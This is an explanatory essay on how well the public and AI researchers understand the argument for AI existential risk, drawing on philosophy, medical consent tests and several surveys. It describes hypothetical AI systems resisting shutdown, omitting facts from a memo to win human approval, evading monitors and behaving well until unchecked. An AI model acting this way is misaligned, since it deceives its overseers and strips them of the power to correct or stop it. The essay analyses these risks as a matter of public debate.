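# Public understanding of AI existential risk: following the argument, grasping its implications and acting on it

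## What understanding an argument about catastrophe involves

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human power over the future. Alan Turing raised a version of it in 1951, when he suggested that machines might eventually take control. For decades afterwards, a small number of philosophers and computer scientists studied it. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought it to a wider audience. Pollsters now ask the public about extinction from AI, campaigners brief legislators on it, and researchers test whether arguments about it change volunteers' minds.

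Much of this work records endorsement, which means agreeing with a claim, whether in a poll, in conversation or by signing a statement, with or without understanding it. Someone may be sure that AI will kill everyone and have no idea why a machine would do so, and a critic may understand the argument well enough to teach it. The difference has some bearing on policy. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe ways in which all or almost all humans might die, and they do so in public because large institutions need a degree of public support before they can take certain actions. People who misunderstand the danger could easily support the wrong measures.

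### One argument in five steps

The argument has many versions. A plain one runs as follows.

1. Leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. Present training methods do not let developers fix a system's goals precisely.
3. Most goals make it useful for a system to survive and to gain resources.
4. People could not reliably stop a system much more capable than themselves.
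5. So building superintelligence by present methods risks human extinction.

The steps of the argument are supported in very uneven ways. For step one, people point to what the companies announce. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the technology, opens its 2025 introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, with the companies' stated goal of building AI general enough to do anything a human can do. That goal falls short of superintelligence, so a careful reader will want a further reason to think that development would continue well past the human level. Readers argued over this on the forum LessWrong, where *The Problem* was also posted. One proposed a softer wording, that humans usually stop competing at a task within a few years of machines becoming competitive at it, and asked whether the core point would survive. Another replied that the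 softer wording made the case for an AI takeover substantially more complicated.

Step two concerns the way developers make these systems. They do not write goals into a program line by line. They run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure, such as the approval of human raters. Hence the contrast in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, between things that people craft and things that people grow. The score measures behaviour, and many different inner goals could produce the same approved behaviour during training. They would come apart only later, when the system had options that it lacked before. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an account of the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives two illustrations. A system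 whose training rewarded expressions of approval might, with more power over its surroundings, drug people so that they express happiness. Or training might leave it with some odd preference that it can best satisfy with something as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. (Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet food carried energy, and then invented a sweetener that carries almost none.)

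The third step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals make the same means useful. A system that designs drugs and a system that trades shares have different goals, but each fails at its task if someone switches it off, and each does better with more computers and more money. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the pattern in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012. On this account, a capable planner would work out that staying switched on helps it reach its goal, even if nobody built a survival instinct into it.

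The argument rests on an unstated assumption that the system has goals. MIRI argues that companies are trying to produce goal-oriented behaviour because it is economically useful, and that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially goal-oriented behaviour. Even if that is right, something useful for the system's goals may be far from worth a war with humanity. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) discuss a shorter argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. One of their critics objected that instrumental convergence may not push a system as far as destroying humanity.

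Step four concerns whether people could detect a dangerous system and then restrain it or switch it off. If they could not, there would be a loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could plausibly deter AI systems vastly more powerful than itself. They add that the period in question is thousands of years, over which even ordinary nation-states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe.

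Because the conclusion refers only to "risks", people who accept it may disagree widely about how large the risk is. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon, but someone who puts it at 2 percent can also accept all five steps of the argument.

### Three levels

The lowest level of understanding is following the steps: being able to restate each premise, say what supports it and say how the premises lead to the conclusion. The philosopher Alison Hills has described in some detail what such an ability consists of. In her paper *Understanding Why* (2016) she treats understanding why something is so as a bundle of abilities. Suppose that p is true and that q is the reason. A person who understands why p can:

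- follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in their own words;
- conclude that p from the information that q;
- conclude that p′ from the information that q′, where these are similar to p and q but not the same;
- given p, supply the right explanation, q;
- given p′, supply the right explanation, q′.

The two abilities that involve a similar case best show whether a person understands the argument or has only learned its words. For example, would step five still follow if developers could set a system's goals exactly, or if the new system were about as capable as a bright graduate? Memorising the five sentences isn't enough to answer these questions. A person who understands the argument can say that setting goals exactly would remove the reason to expect conflict, unless somebody chose bad goals, and that step four would lose its support if the system were merely human-level.

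Hills's account needs one adjustment here. It concerns understanding why something is the case, and a person can understand why p only if p is true and the person believes it. Whether superintelligence would endanger humanity is in dispute, so a test based on her list of abilities has to ask people to suppose that steps one to four hold and explain why step five would follow. Both believers and critics can then demonstrate those abilities.

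A student might restate the argument's five steps, explain how training rewards behaviour, and give the example of the drug designer and the share trader, then ask why anyone would program a machine to hate people. He follows the steps but has missed something they imply.

Grasping the argument's implications means being able to say what else must be true if it is right, including things nobody has spelled out. The standard example is that an AI need not hate people to kill them. Step three concerns only goals and what is useful for reaching them, and people can stand in the way of a goal whether or not the system hates them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) begins with a section headed "The Wrong Question: Will AI Hate Humanity?" Critch and Tsimerman sort scenarios into five groups. Four involve an intent to kill, held by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself,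 and the fifth involves no such intent. This division helps to show that intent and malice differ. A system that killed people to prevent them from switching it off would intend their deaths but need not hate them, just as a farmer need not hate the weeds he kills.

For the same reason, none of the argument's five steps depends on the system being conscious. A chess program defends its king because the game requires it, and nobody supposes that the program is afraid. A more general system could likewise protect its own power supply because its task requires it. The objection that machines have no feelings therefore does not refute the argument.

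The argument also implies, less obviously, that there may be no second attempt. Engineers ordinarily learn from failure. After a bridge falls, an inquiry finds the cause and later bridges are designed to avoid it. This works only if people survive the failure and can still correct it. If steps three and four both hold, people may lose that ability, since a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to prevent correction and people would have no reliable way to overcome its resistance. People can practice on earlier, weaker systems, but only in conditions where step four does not yet hold.

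Understanding the argument also involves knowing which step, if false, breaks it. Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", in each of which humanity survives because one of their argument's two premises fails. Either scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that lead them to spare people, or people reliably detect and disable systems that would not spare them.

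These stories map onto the five-step version fairly well, except at step one. If step two is false, developers can choose safe goals. If step three is false, a system with the wrong goals has no particular reason to resist correction. If step four is false, people can correct the system whether it resists or not. Any of these would break the argument. But if step one were false and no company were trying to build superintelligence, building it by present methods could still risk extinction, just as drinking bleach is dangerous even in a house where nobody intends to drink any. The conclusion rests on steps two to four, and step one makes it urgent. Someone who notices this without being prompted understands the argument well.

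The builder's character offers little protection, which is another point that seldom gets spelled out. Step two is about methods, so a conscientious company that used the same methods as a reckless one would face the same difficulty.

Someone can explain every step of the argument so far and still misjudge what it implies. Imagine a civil servant who knows that the danger does not depend on malice or consciousness, sees why there might be no second attempt, and can say what each step contributes. Her minister asks what the argument, if right, would mean for the law. She recommends that companies test each finished system for dangerous behaviour before they sell it. If the argument is right, that is too late, though it is a sensible rule for consumer products. The danger begins when the system runs inside the company, well before anyone sells it, and if a test on a finished superintelligence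 goes wrong, nobody may get to repeat it.

She lacks the third level of understanding, which is being able to say what the argument, if right, would change in policy or in one's own conduct. The obvious possibilities for policy are rules that apply before a system exists, such as limits on what companies may build. As for conduct, a young engineer might accept a different job, or a voter might ask a candidate different questions.

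People who see the consequences need not agree on a policy. Cappelen and colleagues hold that their survival stories call for different responses, which makes sense, since a person who puts her hope in a ban has reason to work on treaties, while one who puts it in detection and shutdown has reason to work on monitoring. Others accept that the risk could be real but deny that it calls for much special effort. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one such position in numbered premises: AI poses an existential risk only through human frailty; so people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailty; they have independent reasons to do that; therefore scenarios of superintelligence and takeover deserve few resources of their own. The paper rightly marks the last premise as open to debate, since a general effort against human weakness might do nothing about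 the technical difficulty in step two. Still, someone who argues this way has considered what to do about the risk and reached an answer.

### Understanding without agreement

A person can understand the argument at all three levels and still think it is wrong. A computer-security engineer, for example, might restate the steps, draw out the implications and explain why, if the argument were right, governments should act before anyone builds the system, yet reject step four. She might argue that people own the machines every AI system runs on and supply the power, and that developers can confine a system, limit its permissions and use other systems to monitor it. She might add that weaker systems will come first, so people will learn how AI systems evade controls while they can still stop them.

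Her position is close to the survival story in which people detect and disable dangerous systems. One reply is that monitoring would have to work for every dangerous system, for as long as such systems exist. Another is that a capable system might behave well until it no longer had to. Whether or not these replies convince her, she understands the argument about as well as anyone could ask, because she knows which step she denies and what would count against her, such as a run of trials in which quite modest systems evaded their monitors.

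Not all disagreement is like hers. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks published opinions on AI risk into numbered premises, includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In this reconstruction, he holds that the argument contradicts itself because it describes systems capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail them. The five-step version does not have this flaw, though other versions may. Step two is about what a system pursues, not how capable it is, and a very capable system can pursue an unintended goal effectively. Andreessen's other complaint, that the argument yields no testable hypothesis, is stronger, and someone who understood every step could still raise it.

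Lewis Carroll distinguished denying a premise from denying an inference in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue published in *Mind* in 1895. Philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017). The Tortoise takes two statements from Euclid: (A) things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion (Z) is that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise and Achilles agree that a reader might accept that Z follows from A and B while doubting A and B themselves. This reader is in the same position as the engineer.

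The Tortoise then plays a stranger kind of reader, who accepts A and B but does not accept that if they are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept that as a further premise, C. The Tortoise agrees, but Z follows from A, B and C only if one accepts D, that if those three are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing down steps, and has passed a thousand.

The usual lesson is that drawing a conclusion is an act, and adding another premise cannot replace it. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, described learning to infer as "learning to do something". So a person who accepts each of the four steps has not yet shown that they follow the argument, because following it also requires putting the steps together.

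The Tortoise is irrational to refuse the conclusion because Carroll's premises are certain, but refusing to conclude can be rational when an argument is uncertain. Suppose someone gives each of steps one to four a 70 percent probability and treats them as independent. The probability that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. This person would be right to say yes to each step and no when asked whether all four are true. A researcher who sees only these answers cannot tell whether the person is reasoning this way or making the Tortoise's mistake.

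### Agreement without understanding

In the opposite case, a person believes the conclusion but fails at the first level. He has signed an open letter and tells friends that AI will wipe out humanity. When asked why, he says that robots always turn on their makers in the end and that the experts are frightened. Neither remark is one of the argument's five steps, and he cannot state any of those steps.

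John Henry Newman described this man in 1870 in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent*, a book on religious belief. In the chapter *Notional and Real Assent*, he uses the word "profession" for assents so feeble that they amount to little more than assertion. His examples include the man who calls himself a Tory because he grew up as one, and the disciple who talks fluently about his master's doctrines without really holding them. Newman warns that even knowing the arguments gives no security, since a person can learn them by heart "as a careless schoolboy gets up his Euclid". This is a problem for anyone who wants to test understanding by asking people to repeat what they have heard.

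In Newman's view, someone who says "I do not understand this, but I accept it on authority" is honestly assenting to the authority. He objects to people pretending to have judged the arguments themselves. Most people accept most of science on authority, and a person who worries about AI because well-informed people do may be quite reasonable. They have an opinion about whom to trust, which is different from understanding the argument.

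Newman's main distinction is between notional assent, which is assent to a proposition as an abstraction, and real assent, which is assent to it through a concrete image, usually one that comes from experience. The image has a hold on a person that the abstraction lacks. According to a Gifford lecture on the book, in the Gifford Archives, the distinction applies to propositions about almost any subject, and many of Newman's examples have nothing to do with religion. He observes that calculation proves the stars are billions of miles away, but asks who has any real apprehension of a billion. The deaths of eight billion people might be just as hard to apprehend.

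Newman's best example, in *Real Assents*, is a letter by the Duke of Wellington warning about the state of Britain's defences. Everyone read it and nobody questioned it. People recognised intellectually that the Duke was right, rather than merely taking his word for it, yet for eleven years almost nothing came of it. Then, after an attempt on the life of Louis Napoleon, angry French colonels gave the public something to picture, and a volunteer movement sprang up. By Newman's account, the facts had not changed, but people now imagined the danger instead of only accepting it intellectually.

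Newman's account implies that vivid pictures of AI risk can strengthen the public's real assent without improving its understanding. He writes that the distinctness of an image is no warrant that the thing exists, and that the proper effect of imagination is to intensify an assent, not to create one. A film about murderous robots could produce a very real assent to a picture that contradicts step three. Real assent also doesn't always lead to action, which he thinks comes from hope, fear and the other passions that an image may or may not stir. So some people can recite every practical consequence and feel none of it, while others have a gut-level belief that goes far beyond anything they could explain.

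He adds that one person can check another's grasp of notions, because they are common property, but nobody can make sure that someone else has the images, because those depend on personal experience. This difference bears on how understanding can be measured.

### Lessons from patients' consent

Medicine has had to distinguish knowing facts from applying them to oneself, because doctors need a patient's informed consent and must judge who can give it. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, lists four skills that the legal standards draw on: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating the situation and its consequences, and reasoning, or "manipulating information rationally".

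*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) lists some of the questions doctors use to test each of these skills. To test understanding, the doctor asks the patient to describe in their own words the illness, the recommended treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. (In the teach-back, a scored test, a listener likewise explains the matter in their own words.) To test appreciation, the doctor asks what the patient believes is wrong with their health now and what they believe will happen if they are not treated. To test reasoning, the doctor asks how the patient decided and what makes one option better than another. The last skill requires only a clear and reasonably stable choice.

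A patient can understand the consequences of a choice without appreciating them. The review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes how Leeman used two cases of end-of-life decisions in 1999 to argue that restating the consequences of a choice as facts is different from considering what they mean for oneself. Depression can damage the second ability while leaving the first intact. English judges seem to find the idea of appreciation necessary, even though the drafters of the Mental Capacity Act deliberately left the word out. When *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* sorted the reasons that courts gave in their judgments, appreciation was the largest category.

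Something similar can happen with AI. Somebody can treat the five steps as a puzzle about an imaginary machine, solve it correctly, and never connect it with companies whose products they use every day. Questions about the person's own country, work or plans might reveal this, but questions about the puzzle would not.

The parallel does not extend to requiring agreement. Appelbaum's questions about appreciation ask what the patient believes, and courts have held that patients who do not acknowledge their illness cannot make valid decisions about treating it. That is defensible where a doctor can show that the foot is gangrenous. Nobody can show in the same way that step four is true, so a test that failed people for doubting it would again measure only endorsement. *Assessment of decisional capacity*, a systematic review of the available instruments, found that some score appreciation by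 whether patients acknowledge their illness and others by whether they can anticipate the consequences of a decision. The second method suits a disputed argument much better, since the security engineer can say what would happen if she were wrong.

The medical standard for reasoning firmly supports the critic. It tests how patients reach a decision rather than what they decide, because, as Appelbaum puts it, they have the right to make "unreasonable" choices. His article opens with a 75-year-old woman who refuses the amputation of a gangrenous foot, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. If she understands her condition, appreciates that refusal will probably kill her and can weigh the options, she is competent to refuse.

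An examiner also cannot tell from a diagnosis alone whether a patient is capable of making a treatment decision. Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, gave three assessments to patients in hospital with schizophrenia, major depression or heart disease, and to three matched groups of people who were not ill. The patients with schizophrenia and depression did worse on understanding, but only a minority in any group had significant impairments. Job titles are probably no more reliable than diagnoses for judging who understands an argument about AI.

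Unaided impressions are also unreliable. Appelbaum reports a study in which five physicians watched the same videotaped assessments and judged whether each patient was competent. Their agreement was no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When researchers gave physicians specific legal standards to apply, kappa rose to 0.46, a large gain that still left considerable disagreement. More elaborate instruments are more reliable, but they differ in which patients they identify as impaired, and there is no clear standard for deciding which instrument is correct.

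## Five hundred Americans shown one argument each (2024)

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes how Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who write for the research group AI Impacts, polled Americans about arguments for AI existential risk. They had written up the arguments on the group's wiki and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade other people. The first answers confused them, so they kept polling, and eventually questioned about 570 people in four rounds, including 500 in the main round.

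Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and some pressed a button for a range such as 5 to 25 percent. Each participant then read one of eleven short arguments, answered the question "Do you understand this argument?", said what they thought of it, and rated how compelling they found it on a scale from 1 to 5. Finally, they estimated the probability again and could add comments.

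Ten of the eleven arguments were real, and one was irrelevant. Grace and Young's published version, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), presents each of the ten in two to four numbered lines. The table lists all eleven, roughly in order of how far they raised people's estimates.

| Argument | Gist | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people far more power, and they choose a future that others find catastrophic | Highest group |
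| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands | Highest group |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | Highest group |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will have abilities superior to ours | Middle group |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Middle group |
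| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it decides better | Middle group |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands the mechanisms inside powerful systems | Low group |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms all the competitors | Low group |
| Large impacts | AI will have large effects, and large effects bring large risks | Low group |
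| Music (irrelevant) | AI might contribute substantially to music production | Low group, third from the bottom |
| Expert opinion | Well-placed experts give extinction or disempowerment a real chance | Lowest |

The argument about competent non-aligned agents comes closest to the five steps set out earlier, and it ranked in the middle for effectiveness. The three most effective arguments need much less of that reasoning. The catastrophic tools argument, for example, doesn't depend on AI systems having goals of their own. A participant could therefore raise their estimate of the risk substantially without understanding why a machine would resist being shut down.

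### Small movements and unsteady numbers

In the main round, 65 percent of participants gave the same probability after reading as before, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. For the real arguments, the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

With 500 participants, those percentages mean roughly 100 people went up and 75 went down. If each person who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in fourteen. So the arguments may have had a small effect on average, but the evidence for it is weak.

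The starting estimates of the chance of catastrophe were high, with a mean of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent. One reader who commented on the survey doubted that participants believed their own estimates, since the world would look quite different if they did. The wording may have raised the estimates. "Substantially disempowered" could describe anything from permanent subjection to a world in which software makes most business decisions, and someone picturing the milder outcome could reasonably give a high number.

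People who answered with buttons also gave substantially lower starting probabilities than those who typed a number into an empty text box. Young's explanation, which Grace accepts, is that two of the buttons read "less than 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent", which made low answers easier to notice and seem more socially acceptable. A settled estimate should not depend much on the answer format, so many people probably made up a number on the spot.

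The format also affected how often people appeared to change their minds. Participants with a slider changed their answers more often in both directions, and Grace suspects that many had forgotten their first number and could not select it again. She was surprised that people with buttons changed their answers about as often as people with text boxes, because buttons should hide some changes. Someone who goes from 6 to 24 percent, for example, stays inside the same range.

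Even the averages depend on how Grace and Young converted each button's range into a single number. They used something like the geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together. For the range from 5 to 25 percent, this gives about 11 percent, the same as the overall median. The median participant may have pressed that button, or the match may be a coincidence.

The largest swing came from removing counterarguments from the text. At first, a few counterarguments appeared below each argument. Below catastrophic tools, for instance, were the objections that people may never use a dangerous technology they have developed, and that technologies deadly enough to cause extinction may not be feasible soon. Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about one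 time in eighty, so this small group gives clearer evidence of a shift than the 500 do. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall.

A commenter called this reversal embarrassing for humans and proposed adding a reply to each counterargument. It is less embarrassing if participants judged the page as a whole, because they became less worried after reading a case for worry followed by unanswered objections. But that their views shifted so easily does suggest that few of them had a firm view of which premises were strong. The security engineer described earlier, who rejects one step and knows why, would hardly change her estimate after reading two objections she had already considered.

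### An argument about music

The music text was a control, a deliberately irrelevant argument that researchers show some participants as a baseline for judging reactions to the real ones. Grace and Young introduced it in the same words as the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. But its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production, with no connection to any threat.

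A control is useful because people can change their answers for reasons unrelated to an argument's content. Just being asked twice about human extinction may make it seem more likely, and some people may want to please whoever is trying to persuade them. A change in answers can be attributed to an argument's content only if it is larger than the change seen with the control.

The real arguments failed this test on the 1-to-5 scale. The music argument ranked third of eleven for how compelling respondents found it, and all eleven averaged between 2 and 3.

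The exact ranking deserves little weight. If Grace and Young divided the main round evenly, about 45 people read each argument. If individual ratings also typically lay about one point from their average, chance could easily shift each average by 0.3 in either direction, and all eleven averages fall within a single point. The survey therefore doesn't show that Americans find music more alarming than eight serious arguments about catastrophe, but the serious arguments had no clear lead over an irrelevant one. Grace counts this as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise arguments as more compelling than random noise.

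A kinder explanation is that people were asked how compelling they found the argument, but not told what it was supposed to compel them to believe. The control is a good argument that AI will matter to music, and someone who gave it 4 out of 5 may have meant only that. Others may have rated the clarity of the writing, or shown acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. None of these people would have been wrong about their own reactions, but their ratings wouldn't show whether they had noticed that the conclusion was missing, as anyone who could follow the steps would have.

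Changes in people's probability estimates apparently reflected the content of the arguments better than their opinions of the arguments did. By this measure, the music argument came third from the bottom, close to black boxes, large impacts and multi-agent dynamics, which Grace and Young themselves considered weak. So the people who rated music as fairly compelling did not, on the whole, become much more afraid of AI.

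Still, two real arguments did worse than music at raising estimates. The worst was expert opinion, which surprised Grace because people constantly appeal to experts when they justify concern about AI. The wiki version, AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, gives 5 percent as its example of a worrying expert estimate. That would alarm someone who had put the risk at zero, but the median participant started at 11 percent and the mean was 24 percent. A commenter suggested that many participants had understood the argument and sensibly lowered their estimates after learning that experts were less worried than they were.

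One participant's answers show that the numbers are hard to interpret on their own. This person rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their probability of catastrophe from 26 percent to 0. They wrote that some people expect AI to turn out badly but "most people feels that it is going to a good aspect for future technology".

The participant may have found the argument well made and then deferred to what they took to be majority opinion. If the page included counterarguments, the 4 may have been for the whole discussion. Or the participant may have paid little attention. The comment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is more revealing than either number. It mentions no premise of any argument and could have followed any of the eleven, so it doesn't show that the participant understood the one they read, although the rating of 4 would have suggested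 that they did.

When about 45 people are averaged, one drop of 26 points lowers the result by more than half a point. The typical rise was only 1.3 points, so a few participants like this one could easily change the order of the table.

### An earlier placebo

In an earlier experiment, real arguments did raise concern more than an irrelevant text. For *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), Scott Alexander assigned about 3,600 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth dates. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Average concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, and those who read the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than the placebo group. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

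These were long essays, and 70 percent of participants reported finishing theirs. The participants were also unusual, since only about 2 percent had never heard of the debate over AI risk and most read the blog because they liked its author. One of them objected that people could easily tell the placebo from the real essays, so some might have raised their numbers out of politeness. Grace and Young's control deals better with this problem because the music text had the same introduction as the real arguments, so anyone inclined to be polite felt the same pressure.

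Alexander also asked about separate steps of the argument, such as whether a superintelligent AI would turn hostile and whether a hostile one would defeat humanity. The essays emphasised different steps, so readers who had learned something from an essay should have changed their answers most on the steps it covered. He found little sign of this. He suggested that readers who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers together, though he thought the data were too noisy to be sure. If he was right, the essays changed how people felt about the conclusion more than what they knew about any step.

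### Why most people did not move

Grace and Young call their work a "small and scrappy poll", done to satisfy their own curiosity, without careful analysis or error checking. They found participants through Positly, an online recruitment service. As they remember it, the only requirement was being in America, so the sample may differ from the American public in ways that nobody measured.

The numbers could be mostly noise. People who have no real estimate will give slightly different answers each time, and the effect of the slider suggests that some participants did this. Some also likely paid little attention, since they could have answered nearly every question without reading the argument.

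But many of the 65 percent whose answers did not change may have responded reasonably. Some had probably met the argument before. Others may have thought that four unsupported sentences were poor grounds for changing their minds about the future of humanity. The security engineer would have given the same number twice, but so would someone who never read the text, and the survey results can't be used to distinguish them.

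Strange combinations of answers can make sense. One of Alexander's readers went through the 2016 data and found four participants who gave the maximum score of 10 to three claims: that human-level AI would arrive within a century, that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile, and that it would win. Yet they rated their concern at 1 or 2. Another reader noted that one of the questions assumed no particular efforts to prevent the outcome, so these people may have expected others to deal with it. A third joked that there is no point in worrying if the world is doomed anyway.

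### "Do you understand this argument?"

In principle, answers to this question could distinguish the engineer from the person who skipped the text. Grace and Young published their data but did not report the answers. A tally would probably not help much, because people are poor judges of how well they understand things.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who in 2002 described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's belief that they can explain how things work in much more detail than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) summarises the procedure. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items,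 answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Then they rated their understanding again.

The ratings fell once people had tried to explain. Later researchers calculated from two of the original studies that the illusion has an effect size of 0.49, an average drop of about half a standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary from person to person. Rozenblit and Keil found less overestimation when they asked about facts such as the names of capital cities, the plots of films, or procedures like cooking pasta than when they asked how things such as zippers work.

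Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also found the illusion in children in the second and fourth grades. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. People also show it when they rate how well they understand what a proposed policy would do, and a policy is closer to an argument about AI than a device is.

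The word "understand" causes part of the trouble. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. Likewise, people asked whether they understand something may answer the easy question of what it does when the researcher meant the hard question of how it works.

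The same could easily happen with the survey's arguments. One premise of the argument about competent non-aligned agents is that humans won't figure out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. Every word is familiar, so a participant could honestly say they understood it. Explaining why humans would fail is far harder, and the published summary gives no reason, so anyone who could supply one must have learned it elsewhere. A "yes" is probably more reliable for the expert-opinion argument, which is mostly reported facts.

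According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding just after someone has explained something to them. Participants in Grace and Young's survey were in a similar position because they answered the question right after reading the argument.

Researchers disagree about what causes the illusion. The traditional account is that people mistake a general sense of what something is for knowledge of how it works, and trying to explain it exposes the gaps. The three preregistered studies in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* complicate this account. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms, which they had not tried to explain. Trying to explain one thing may make people more modest about their knowledge in general.

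If so, asking "Do you understand?" again after people try to explain the argument would not solve the survey's problem. A lower rating might mean that someone did not fully understand the argument, or only that they had discovered explaining things is hard. The explanation itself is better evidence, if somebody reads and scores it.

Discovering their own ignorance doesn't reliably change people's opinions either. In an early experiment, people took less extreme positions on political policies after trying to explain them in detail, but later attempts have not consistently reproduced this, as Humiston notes in *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*.

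Expertise does not remove the illusion either. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which people with degrees overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics, such as how WiFi works. So an AI researcher who claims to understand the argument for AI existential risk may need the same test as everyone else.

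## AI researchers asked about the core arguments (2022 to 2025)

Machine-learning researchers should have a head start with the risk argument. They know how training works and have probably seen a system earn a high score in a way its designers didn't want, so step two is unlikely to surprise them. But their work has taught them very little about what a machine much more capable than people would do about its off switch.

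Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, put parts of the argument to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, in conversations of 40 to 60 minutes. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Gates found the other five through recommendations, and remarks in the comments on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) that they had thought about the subject far more than most. The typical interviewee was about 30 years old and had started a PhD six years earlier. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and Gates used GPT-3 as the example of an impressive system.

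### Two steps put to 97 researchers

Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, avoid exploiting people, stay solvent and limit side effects. Gates explained that developers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics that a system can optimise, and that this may still be true in future. Gates then asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. This "alignment problem" is close to step two.

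In the next part of the story, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it tries to prevent that. If it needs human approval and the humans want a one-page memo, it leaves things out of it. Gates pointed out that nobody had given this system a survival drive. Gates then asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid shutdown and other limits, and whether this is dangerous. Gates called this "instrumental incentives", which is essentially instrumental convergence, or step three.

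Gates and Maheen Shermohammed counted the answers in a statistical report, *analyze transcripts*. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58 percent) called it valid at some point. Of the 91 who responded to the instrumental incentives argument, 55 (60 percent) did the same.

These figures count anyone who accepted an argument at some point in the interview, even if they also rejected it. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid within the hour. If people who said both were counted as rejecting the argument, acceptance would be at most 39 percent for the alignment argument and at most 44 percent for the instrumental incentives argument. Such wavering is to be expected from people thinking aloud about an unfamiliar argument, but it means that one could defensibly report from the same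 interviews either that most AI researchers accepted the argument or that most rejected it.

Both questions also combined two claims. A researcher could agree that systems, like human employees, will not do exactly what they were meant to, but deny that this is dangerous. She would then answer "no" even though she accepts most of step two.

Many people accepted one argument and not the other. Among the 68 academics who responded to both, 44 percent accepted both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 35 percent would be expected to accept both, given the overall rates. So the researchers were probably not just expressing a general attitude for or against worrying about AI, although some of the difference may come from the scoring. One person labelled most of the answers, knowing whose they were, and Shermohammed and Gates describe the process as "somewhat haphazard".

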